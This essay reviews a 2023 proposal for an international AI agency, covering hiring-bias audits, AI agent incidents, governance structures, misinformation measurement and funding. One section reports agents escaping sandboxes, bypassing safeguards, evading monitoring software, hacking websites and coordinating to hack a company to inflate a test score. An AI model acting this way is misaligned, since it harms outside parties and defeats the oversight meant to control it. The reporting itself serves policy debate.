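The auditors would then repeat the exercise for other jobs and with other wordings of the question. A chatbot might favour men as warehouse managers and women as nurses, and an average over both jobs could show no bias. Swapping names and pronouns also misses other clues to gender in real files. A gap of several years for childcare, or a season as captain of a women's football team, can point to a candidate's gender even after someone has deleted the name.

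Whether this chatbot passes depends on the rule. Since 1978, American regulators have, as a rule of thumb, treated a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The women's rate is 85% of the men's, so the chatbot passes. It would fail a rule that nobody's result may depend on gender, because the two copies of each file were otherwise identical. The audit cannot settle which rule is right, but it can show lawmakers that the choice matters, and that a chatbot can satisfy the four-fifths rule while denying 60 women in every 1,000 an interview they would have received as men.

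Someone also has to decide who is responsible when a manager uses ChatGPT for hiring. OpenAI did not sell it for that purpose, and the manager may never tell the employer. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but an employer may not think of a general chatbot as a hiring tool. The EU's AI Act deals with the problem more directly. It lists hiring as a high-risk use, and once those provisions apply, a business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of the system's maker. Marcus and Reuel wanted this sort of rule for off-label use, and lawmakers wrote it without an international agency.

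Audits of language models for gender bias in hiring have produced conflicting results. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested language models that rank CVs by how well they match a job description, and found that the models favoured men's names. David Rozado (2025) asked 22 chatbots to choose between two CVs and found that they favoured women's. Both findings can be right, since the tasks were different. But a regulator who has to approve or reject a product needs an official test, and somebody with authority has to choose it.

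### AI agents and the recall call

The article's newest example, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, put an LLM in a loop. The user types a goal, and the model writes a list of tasks, carries out one by searching the web or running code, reads the result, revises the list and repeats. Marcus and Reuel thought running models this way "may or may not prove to be safe". They quoted Marek Rosa, who runs the AI company GoodAI, describing a world where nobody follows the conversations of billions of agents and people might need a kind of antivirus software against them.

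An audit of an agent resembles the hiring audit, except that the auditors watch what the agent does. They put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can do no damage, give it a task it can complete only by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule. The count would inform rules about which actions need a person's approval, whether an agent may hold passwords, and which incidents a company has to report.

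Companies now run such tests on a large scale. In *Scoop*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that it had designed these tasks so that nobody could solve them without escaping. But even a low rate produces many incidents when a company runs hundreds of thousands of tests. At 1%, a million runs would produce 10,000.

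By September 2026, according to Mills's unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, both in testing and in the real world. Agents had bypassed safeguards, hijacked websites and tried to get around the software monitoring them. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. In the case that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the most severe, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

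Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or fee. Some involved US government agency websites. The company said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September.

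Marcus was not reassured. In late September, he had already called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), where he also wondered about the minority of incidents that were not harmless. The day after Anthropic's disclosure, he wrote in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) that companies should withdraw such agents until they could fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". He blamed the Trump administration for asking only for more disclosure.

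The incidents largely vindicate the choice of agents as an example in 2023, when they were mostly hobbyist projects and few people outside the field had heard of them. They give less support to the Economist article's remedy, which was to keep experts on call. Experts could have offered little guidance in September 2026 without the companies' records, and the public learned of the incidents from the companies and from reporters. The agency would have needed a right to see those records for its advice to be of much use.

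The comparison with car recalls only partly fits. A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own computers for every customer overnight, which is far easier than getting a million cars to a garage, but nobody can recall an agent that people have already downloaded. A car recall also starts from a defined fault and ends with a repair that an engineer can check. There is no such definition for an "open-ended" agent, which might include a coding assistant that looks things up on the web, and no agreed test for when an agent is fixed. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. Without a test, a government recall would either never end or end when the companies said so.

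Marcus addressed both posts to the American government. He did not ask for an international body to order the recall, and the agency in the Economist article would have had no power to do so.

### One body or several

The recall shows the appeal of combining research and rule-making. A government that bans unsafe agents needs researchers to identify them, and researchers who design a good test need someone with the authority to make companies take it. If both work in one agency, the rule-writers learn early what nobody can yet measure, and the researchers learn which questions matter legally. The hiring audit would go faster if the person choosing the four-fifths rule could talk to the person counting the CVs. Authority would also help with the access problem that Ho and colleagues foresee, since a regulator can make access a condition of selling a product, while a laboratory can only request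 it.

Ho and colleagues give the most careful survey of the alternatives. They list eight things that international institutions might do about AI and group them into four possible bodies. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from OpenAI and several universities.

| Body | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Get experts to agree on benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Thin science and political pressure |
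| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Write safety standards, help countries adopt them, perhaps check compliance | ICAO, the IAEA | Keeping up with AI and getting countries to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries | Spreading dangerous technology along with the useful kind |
| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research | CERN and the fusion project ITER | Getting access to models and drawing researchers away from companies |

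"International Institutions for Advanced AI" cites the Economist article as a proposal for the governance organisation, though half of that proposal fits the safety project. In discussing which bodies could merge, the paper calls the commission and the safety project an "obvious pairing" and says the collaborative could easily take on safety research. None of its examples joins the research body to the one that writes and enforces standards. It does not argue against such a merger or claim that its own grouping is the best.

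There are good reasons to keep research and rule-making apart. The IAEA has a double mandate, to promote nuclear technology and to police it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same two jobs, and critics accused it of going easy on the industry it was building up. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency. The IAEA kept both jobs, probably because technical help was part of what made inspection acceptable to governments. Ho and colleagues consider a similar bargain for AI, in which countries that accept the rules get access to advanced systems or computing power.

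Marcus and Reuel's agency would have a milder conflict of interest, since it would build tools for auditing AI and not promote the sale of AI. It might still favour its own tests over better ones from outside, and be slow to admit that a test behind one of its rules was faulty. The conflict would become serious if the agency also took on the role of the CERN for AI proposed in 2017, which was to build AI, because it would then be writing rules for its own products.

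Politics could also slow the research. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow, and want a clear buffer between experts and governments. At the IPCC, for example, government representatives go through key documents line by line with the scientists. Climate science is at least an established discipline, which AI safety mostly is not. Large research projects can be slow even when they don't set rules. ITER's partners signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to run a first experiment about ten years later, but ITER now plans to start research in 2034. A test for AI agents that took a tenth as long to develop would be out of date by the time it was finished.

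Relying on a single body also means that if a large member withdrew or stopped funding it, testing and rule-making would both stop.

The best working example of a body that combines research and rule-making is the World Anti-Doping Agency, a nonprofit foundation that governments and the Olympic movement set up in 1999. It writes the rules on banned drugs in sport, pays for research into detecting them, and accredits the laboratories that analyse athletes' samples. Governments back its code through a separate treaty. The agency is closer to what Marcus and Reuel describe than the IAEA or ICAO, although they do not mention it. It also illustrates the risks of the combination. After reporters revealed in 2024 that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive three years earlier and escaped punishment, American officials accused the agency of a cover-up, which it denied. The United States then withheld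 its contribution, putting the funding of both research and rule-making in doubt.

Many scholars expect, or prefer, several bodies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", the international relations term for several institutions that deal with overlapping parts of a problem with none in charge. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil doubts that a single global agency could handle the variety of issues AI raises or manage the rival priorities of the UN's members. The article's examples support him. Biased hiring calls for employment lawyers, new toxins for chemists and rogue agents for security engineers, and an agency with enough of each would be very large.

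The Global AI Observatory, which Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and several colleagues proposed in 2023, is a deliberately smaller idea. It would collect facts and leave regulation to others, somewhat as the IPCC does for climate. It would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of the most important systems, and publish a yearly report. The observatory would have been useful in September 2026, when the best public estimate of the number of agent incidents came from a reporter's anonymous sources, though it would still have depended on companies or governments to send in reports.

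Dividing the work among several bodies also has drawbacks. Companies and governments can choose the one most favorable to them, small countries cannot afford to send experts to all of them, and problems that fall between two mandates may get no attention. The result is an international version of the patchwork that Marcus and Reuel complain about. More recently, Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue for a single agency because they think AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states.

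On balance, research and rule-making probably belong in separate bodies with a formal link between them. The regulator could require companies to open their models to the researchers, who would publish their findings whether or not the regulator liked them. This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of combining the two, and if one body collapsed, the other could continue.

### Who does the work now

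National governments have taken on much of the proposal's research role. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test new models, often before release, and give away testing software. They rely on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. The United States set up a similar institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with more emphasis on competitiveness. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU, but not China, formed an international network of such institutes, which has run joint tests. The other institutes kept working after Washington changed direction, which is some evidence for having several bodies.

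The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to combining research and rule-making. The AI Act allows the Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their makers. The office employs technical staff and pays outsiders for some of its technical work. It has the authority that the British institute lacks, though only over companies that do business in the EU.

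Reuel continued her research on the problem in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), written with Ben Bucknall and many others, which surveys the tools that governing AI would require. The paper defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", which is close to the technical half of the agency's job. The tools include ways to assess systems, give outsiders safe access to them, and verify what companies say about their models. Many were still missing more than a year after the Economist article.

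In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Amelia Hardy and colleagues checked 24 AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, against 46 good practices. Most of the benchmarks' makers did not report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, or make their results easy to reproduce. A regulator that based a pass mark on such a benchmark could ban one chatbot and approve another because of chance.

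## Measuring misinformation

Marcus and Reuel wanted the agency's technical work on misinformation to start by measuring how much of it exists, how fast it is growing, and how much AI adds. They imagined automated or semi-automated tools for this, and remarked that existing technology was "better at generating misinformation than detecting it". Better detectors would help, but answering each question also requires a definition of misinformation and a sample of content, and most of the companies that could supply a sample do not provide one.

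### How much there is

The amount of misinformation can mean the share of posts that are false or the share of views that go to false posts. Suppose a hypothetical platform carries 1,000 posts about vaccines in a week, 50 of them false, and the 1,000 posts draw a million views. Misinformation is 5% of the posts. If only the posters' friends read the 50 false posts, those posts might draw 2,000 views, or 0.2% of the total. If one of them goes viral and the 50 together draw 200,000 views, the share is 20%.

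Marcus told Fox News that bad actors could use ChatGPT to "write billions of pieces of misinformation in a single day". This claim is about how much misinformation people could write, but the harm would also depend on how many people read it.

A researcher needs a random sample of all posts to estimate what share are false, and a random sample of views to estimate how much of what people see is false. Sampling views gives popular posts a better chance of selection. Only the platform has the full list from which to draw either sample. On encrypted messaging services such as WhatsApp, even the company cannot read the messages, so nobody can sample them.

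The most thorough attempt so far is *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), by a group of European fact-checkers and academics led by Science Feedback, an organisation that checks scientific claims. In March and April 2025, the group collected about 2.6 million posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain by searching for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. From these they drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Professional fact-checkers then read or watched each post and decided whether it made a verifiably false or misleading claim that might cause public harm.

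The group repeated the exercise in October 2025 with about 3.3 million posts and published the results in Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The table shows the share of misinformation in each round, with 95% intervals in brackets. The spring figures come from *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026), a fuller reanalysis by some of the same researchers.

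| Platform | March–April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.7% (14.8–26.9) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
| Facebook | 14.0% (12.0–16.0) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| X | 9.3% (6.6–13.6) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
| YouTube | 8.2% (5.7–11.0) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
| Instagram | 7.6% (6.2–9.0) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 1.7% (0.9–2.6) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

The 25% misinformation rate does not apply to everything people watch on TikTok. The fact-checkers left out sport, entertainment and everything else unrelated to public affairs, and half of the keywords were either ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of misleading posts ("climate scam"). If one in ten of the videos a person watches deals with these subjects, a 25% rate means about 2.5% of that person's viewing is misinformation.

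This partly explains a dispute among researchers. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that most people see little false content online, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who seek it out. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues replied in the same journal that misinformation was a bigger threat to democracy than this suggested. False content can be a small share of everything people view and still a large share of what they see about vaccines or Ukraine. Which share matters more depends on the harm in question.

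The measured rate of misinformation depends as much on the definition as on the denominator. Science Feedback's fact-checkers had separate categories for abuse and for "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without stating anything false. Adding both categories raises the October figure from 25% to 43% on TikTok and from 11% to 32% on X. When two fact-checkers independently judged the same post, they chose the same category 85% of the time, which is respectable for such a subjective task but means that about one post in seven had no obvious label.

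Amarasinghe and colleagues examined which source of error mattered most. Senior fact-checkers had reviewed a fifth of their junior colleagues' labels, and applying the corrections to the rest raised the estimate for every platform, including YouTube's from 6.8% to 8.3%. The corrections made the estimates only slightly less certain. The choice of keywords added much more uncertainty. When the researchers randomly resampled the keyword list to simulate choosing different words, TikTok's interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%, and the interval for posts in Slovak became about five times as wide. They could do this only for TikTok, YouTube and X, so Facebook's interval in the table is probably too narrow. The platforms could remove this source of error by providing a random sample of posts, which would make keywords unnecessary.

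### Correcting an imperfect detector

Fact-checkers labelled about 12,000 posts in each round. Software could label millions, which is presumably why Marcus and Reuel wanted automated tools. But software makes mistakes, and when misinformation is rare, most of the posts it flags may be false positives.

Two numbers describe how good a detector is. Its sensitivity is the share of misinformation that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everything else that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged posts are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

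flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Rearranging gives the figure a researcher wants:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 8% of posts. The true prevalence of misinformation is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 4%. In a sample of 10,000 posts, 400 would be misinformation, and the detector would catch 320 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,600, which is 480. The total of 800 flagged posts is twice the true figure, and three in five of them are not misinformation. A statistician can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong, but a government would need to know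 that to penalise the right people.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the specificity were 97%, the same 8% of flags would mean a prevalence of 6.5%. At 93% it would mean 1.4%, and at 92% it would mean zero, because the detector would flag 8% of posts on a platform with no misinformation. Researchers therefore have to know the specificity to within a percentage point or so. They can find out only by having people check a sizable sample of the posts in question, so the measurement can be semi-automated at most.

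*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of correction on a large scale, though to text written or edited by AI rather than to falsehoods. The researchers ran detectors over 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to August 2026, taken from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web. Pages from before ChatGPT contain almost no AI text, so nearly every flag on them is a false alarm, which let the researchers measure each detector's specificity directly. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI text.

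Nobody can use the same trick for misinformation, since there was no period when the web was free of it.

They also found that error rates depend heavily on the material. One detector raised fewer false alarms than a second on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. The second caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. An agency that tested its misinformation detector on American news and then applied it to Slovak health videos could get badly wrong results without knowing it.

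Detectors also get worse over time. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested specialised detectors and general AI models on images posted on X, and found that both became steadily worse at telling AI-made images from authentic ones as image generators improved. Such a decline can hide a rise in misinformation. If misinformation rose from 4% to 6% of posts while the sensitivity of the detector in the example fell from 80% to 50%, the share of posts flagged would fall from 8% to 7.7%.

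### How fast it is growing

To measure growth in misinformation, a researcher has to apply the same definition to the same kind of sample at two dates, and the samples have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5% of posts, a researcher needs nearly 7,000 labelled posts at each date, whereas Science Feedback's group labels about 2,000 per platform. Marcus and Reuel asked about the volume of misinformation, which can double while its share of posts stays the same if people post twice as much.

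Data on misinformation have to be collected at the time, because platforms and users delete posts, and false posts are probably more likely to be deleted. A researcher who collected posts from 2022 today would find less misinformation than there was, and would see false growth when comparing them with current posts. Only the platforms might still have a full record.

Science Feedback's two rounds are the best comparison available. Prevalence barely moved on four platforms but rose on TikTok and YouTube, and Science Feedback treats both increases as real. The evidence for TikTok is weak, because the October figure of 25% falls inside the wide interval that Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated for the spring. A real increase is more likely on YouTube, where the 12.3% figure lies above the spring interval. But only TikTok and YouTube gave the researchers direct access to search their data between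 the first round and the second, so some of the increase may come from finding posts that the first round missed.

Counts of AI-written news sites have the same problem in a more serious form. In spring 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 and then, within weeks, 125, according to MediaPost's *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double*. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* explains that the analysts found the first sites by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. Many of the sites added to the second count probably existed already, so the increase is not a reliable measure of growth.

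NewsGuard counts sites where AI produces much of the content without serious human oversight, whether or not they publish anything false. By March 2026 it had found 3,006, more than double the number a year earlier, and was adding 300 to 500 a month. A full year at that pace would have added at least 3,600, more than its entire list, so the pace must have jumped recently. NewsGuard had just brought in automatic detection software, with analysts to remove the false alarms. The number of sites has surely grown a lot since 2023, but nobody can say how much of the recorded increase comes from better searching.

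The web study by Visokay and colleagues is the most reliable on growth, because it applies one method to every year. AI text spread by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Much of it is on sites few people visit. The researchers ranked websites by how many well-connected sites link to them. In the bottom tier, which includes dog-walking services and a Swedish rabbit breeder, 27.5% of pages had AI text, compared with 11.6% in the top tier of a few hundred sites such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The study is good evidence that AI text is spreading quickly on the web, but AI-written pages may be accurate, and the study did not measure whether they are.

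### How much AI contributes

The third question is the hardest, because AI's share of misinformation is not the same as its contribution. Suppose fact-checkers find 400 false items one year and 420 the next:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | 4 | 42 |
| Made without AI | 396 | 378 |
| Total | 400 | 420 |

Suppose a sample of misinformation contains 400 items in the first year, 4 of them made with AI, and 420 in the second, 42 of them made with AI. AI's share has risen from 1% to 10%, but the total has risen by only 5%. There are 18 fewer items made without AI, presumably in part because some people who used to doctor photographs by hand have switched tools. If the total would have stayed at 400 without AI, then AI added 20 items, not 42. If it would have fallen to 350, AI added 70. No sample can show what would have happened without AI, but researchers could get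 closer by comparing countries or languages that gained good AI tools at different times. For that they would need the platforms' records of what people posted, and ideally the AI companies' records of what people generated.

So far, researchers have measured the share of misinformation that uses AI. In October 2025, Science Feedback's fact-checkers found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the misinformation on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. These are minimum figures, because the fact-checkers judged by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text. More than half of the AI-made misinformation on TikTok and YouTube was about health. One YouTube video with 61,700 views featured "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat who claimed that honey raises testosterone. It had no notice that the doctor did not exist.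 Across all platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation carried a visible label.

Misinformation made up 25% of the relevant TikTok posts, and 24% of that misinformation involved AI, so AI-made misinformation was about 6% of those posts. The first round did not record AI use, so nobody knows whether AI accounts for TikTok's apparent rise in misinformation of roughly five points since the spring or replaced other kinds of falsehood.

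Chrysidis and colleagues looked at a longer period on one platform, X, where volunteers can attach corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. They collected about 66,000 pairs of notes and posts about images and 86,000 about videos, from notes written up to January 2026, and sorted them by type, mostly with software. AI had generated 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos. Real pictures or footage with a false caption, such as old footage presented as today's news, made up 60% of the images and 76% of the videos.

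Two of their findings suggest that AI is adding to the problem. Notes on conventionally edited images stayed fairly level while notes on AI-made ones climbed, often just after the release of a new image or video generator, so AI does not seem to have simply replaced Photoshop. AI images were also more than one and a half times as common among viral posts as among noted posts in general, although people tended to "like" them rather than argue about them. But volunteers choose which posts to correct, and their interest in AI fakes may have grown along with the fakes, a problem that a random sample would avoid.

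### The forecast of a tsunami

Marcus and Reuel open their Economist article by saying that many AI experts worry the new tools could create "a tsunami of misinformation" and threaten the 2024 American election. Marcus shared this worry and had predicted a "train wreck".

The best-known evidence against this is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had predicted that AI would not lead to a misinformation apocalypse, reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's list of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. Half of the cases were not deceptive, and they estimated that content similar to the rest would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply, because people who want to believe the worst of a politician already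 have plenty of material and more of it changes little. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make and fight political content, similarly found that creators often make their use of AI obvious and use it for promotion.

There are good objections to this. A list of known fakes leaves out any that fooled everyone. The cost comparison covers single items, while the fear in 2023 was that AI would let one person produce thousands of versions, each for a different audience. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* calls the early alarm premature, but finds it "similarly impetuous" to declare that AI did not matter in 2024, because there was too little data to support either conclusion.

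More recent evidence shows many fakes, but not a tsunami. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) gathered 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and were seen tens of millions of times. Their share of all views can't be calculated without the total for the same 15 months. Science Feedback's October sample allows a rough estimate of the share, since AI-made misinformation received about 34 million of the sample's 1.9 billion views, or just under 2%.

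Misinformation can be much worse during a crisis. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that hundreds of AI-generated videos spread on X after Israel and the United States attacked Iran, and that one of them fooled an ambassador. An annual average would hide an event like this, which would do the most damage in the days before an election.

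The same article argues that the obsession with fake videos distracts from a bigger danger, AI-written text. This may be right, but it would be hard to check because Science Feedback's fact-checkers could not identify AI text, the Community Notes study covers only images and videos, and the web study does not assess whether content is true. If AI adds to misinformation mainly through thousands of plausible comments and articles, the figures so far would mostly miss it.

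As far as anyone can tell from lists of incidents, the article's forecast of a tsunami of misinformation in 2024 was wrong. The evidence better fits the "gradual erosion of information integrity" that the UN's scientific panel on AI described in July 2026, in a preliminary report quoted in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*. Measuring the prevalence of misinformation cannot test the article's other prediction, that it would create "an atmosphere of total distrust", because people may stop believing real footage even if fakes remain rare.

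The dispute still supports Marcus and Reuel's proposal. If someone had started sampling posts in the summer of 2023, there would now be measurements from before, during and after the 2024 elections. Instead, the first comparable figures for six platforms date from spring 2025, and both sides rely on lists of anecdotes to argue about 2024.

### Who will hand over the data

The main obstacle was access to data rather than technology. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data for studying risks to society. Science Feedback's group invoked the act in December 2024 to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn provided it.

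TikTok and YouTube eventually let the researchers query their data, but only by keyword or date, so a random sample was still impossible. X rejected the request in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements, and had not answered the appeal by February 2026. For Facebook and Instagram, the researchers used Meta's own search tool, which let them download only posts by larger accounts (on Instagram, those with a verified badge or at least 25,000 followers). A false rumour spread by thousands of small accounts would not show up in the downloads. In January 2026 the group also asked the platforms how much money individual accounts earn, but had received no reply when it published its report in March.

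The European Commission has started to enforce the rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But a law covering some 450 million people produced one proper sample out of six, so a new nonprofit with no legal powers could not have expected to do better in 2023. The agency in the Economist article would have needed government backing to answer even the first of its questions. With a monthly random sample of views from each platform, a few dozen fact-checkers using existing methods could answer the first two questions fairly well.

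### The International Panel on the Information Environment

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a nonprofit modeled on the IPCC, has taken up part of the job. It started in May 2023, about a month after the Economist article, and is based in Switzerland. According to Tech Policy Press, it brings together more than 500 researchers from 75 countries. Its members review existing research on a question and publish their conclusions.

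Two of the expert groups listed on the IPIE website are close to what Marcus and Reuel had in mind. One is working on an index of the information environment, which would allow comparisons of its condition between places and over time, and the other works on standards for AI audits. The panel has also reported widespread incidents involving generative AI in national elections in 2024. The IPIE is thus a global body of scientists that works on both misinformation and AI auditing, but it has no connection with the International Agency for AI.

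So far the IPIE has been better placed to summarise evidence than to produce it. One of its best-known results, that 72% of experts expect the global information environment to get worse, is a survey of opinion. An expert who had read every study in the field would still have to guess the amount of misinformation in most countries, because Science Feedback's figures cover only four. As a panel that reviews published research, the IPIE depends on others to collect data, and it has no more power than Science Feedback to make X hand over a sample.

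## Neutral status, nonprofit form and funding

Marcus and Reuel proposed no budget for their agency and did not say how much of the "support from governments, big business and society" should come from each. They also wanted "buy-in" from large technology companies, because they thought no solution would succeed unless both governments and companies supported it. In his TED talk, Marcus left open whether the UN, a group of states or philanthropists would pay, but he soon turned to philanthropists.

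Funding affects the agency's neutrality, which Marcus and Reuel also asked for. An agency that audits chatbots will eventually have to publish results that embarrass Google, the American government or a charity that a foundation favours. It needs some protection if the company, government or foundation concerned is paying its staff.

### Private nonprofit or treaty body

"Non-profit" means only that an organisation pays no profits to owners, which is true of both the IAEA and a village charity. It matters much more whether private individuals or governments found the agency.

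| | Private nonprofit | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | A few people register it under one country's law | Governments sign a treaty and then ratify it at home |
| Income | Donations, grants, contracts and fees, which the payers can stop | Dues that members owe under a formula, plus voluntary gifts |
| Powers | Whatever others accept by contract, or a government adds by law | Whatever members agreed to in the treaty |
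| Immunity | Normally none | Members usually exempt it from lawsuits and taxes |

A private nonprofit is much quicker to set up than an intergovernmental agency. The IAEA's statute came into force in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the UN in December 1953. Marcus, Reuel and Bakker announced CATAI less than three months after the Economist article of April 2023.

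Legal immunity matters even to an agency that does no inspections. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but the nonprofit still had to defend itself. An agency that measured misinformation on X, as Marcus and Reuel proposed, would run the same risk unless it had immunity or a large legal budget.

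Some organisations, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, have combined the two forms. The Committee began in 1863 as a private association in Geneva, and it still is one under Swiss law. Governments later gave it tasks in the Geneva Conventions, such as visiting prisoners of war, and many have granted it immunity by separate agreement. The example is encouraging for Marcus and Reuel because governments admit a neutral nonprofit to their prisons. But governments did not give the Committee the right to visit prisoners of war until 1929, after it had spent decades showing that it did not take sides.

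### Neutral toward whom

Marcus and Reuel do not define "neutral". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) came closer to a definition in a proposal for an AI safety organisation that would produce analyses "independent of opinion and commercial bias" and draw its experts from around the world. An agency would need a similar standard for its dealings with governments and donors.

It is hard for a private body to be neutral between governments because it has to obey the law of the country where it is registered. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, is a Californian corporation, and the US government oversaw it until 2016, an arrangement many other governments resented. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off Russia's domains. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. It could take that position partly because its task is narrow and technical.

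An AI agency registered in California would have to follow American sanctions and export controls, even if its charter declared it neutral. To open an office in China, it would have to register with the police under a law on foreign nonprofits that took effect in 2017, and find an official Chinese sponsor. Registering in Switzerland would avoid the American rules but not the Chinese ones. Chesterman and Hall raise a related objection to the US-led forum that Sam Altman proposed in July 2026. They think it would be better than nothing, but point out that Altman does not mention the UN.

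Neutrality towards companies is a different kind of problem, because the agency needs their cooperation. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, brings companies and campaigners together to agree on good practice. Companies joined and paid, but the digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the partnership changed its corporate members' behaviour.

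The Reason Foundation objected that an international agency would politicise AI. This objection is fair when applied to rules but weaker when applied to measurement. People of any political view could do the counting in the hiring audit described earlier, but choosing the pass mark is a political decision that no agency could make neutrally. The same is true of deciding how to penalise the spread of misinformation.

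Even measuring misinformation can provoke opposition. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false rumours about American elections, faced lawsuits and congressional subpoenas from people who regarded its work as censorship. Stanford scaled it back in 2024. Its respectable funders, including Omidyar Network, which gave it $600,000 in 2022, did not convince its critics that it was neutral.

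### CATAI

CATAI was Marcus and Reuel's attempt to start without waiting for governments. Marcus's *Jumpstarting AI Governance* announced the centre in July 2023, the day after he launched it in a keynote speech at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The ITU held the summit on 6 and 7 July, according to ITU News' *A critical moment for global AI governance* (2023). Marcus named the centre's first philanthropic partner as Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam.

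The agency would offer "governance-in-a-box", a package of ready-made tools, training, consulting and best practices for regulating AI. Countries without their own experts would get the package at minimal cost, with philanthropy paying part of it, and could adapt it to local needs. The tools would cover auditing, the examination of models before release, bias, reliability and misinformation.

CATAI was a much smaller idea than the agency proposed in *The Economist*. It would have offered governments the same package one at a time, rather than making rules or bringing governments together to agree on them. Marcus hoped common practice would follow. He argued that there was "safety in numbers", because big technology companies would have to take procedures seriously if many countries used them. He also expected this approach to be quick.

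The first argument depends on which countries sign up. The countries that most need a package are those that cannot afford a regulator, and most of them are small markets that a company could leave without losing much. Fifty such countries with identical rules would have some influence, but probably less than the European Union alone.

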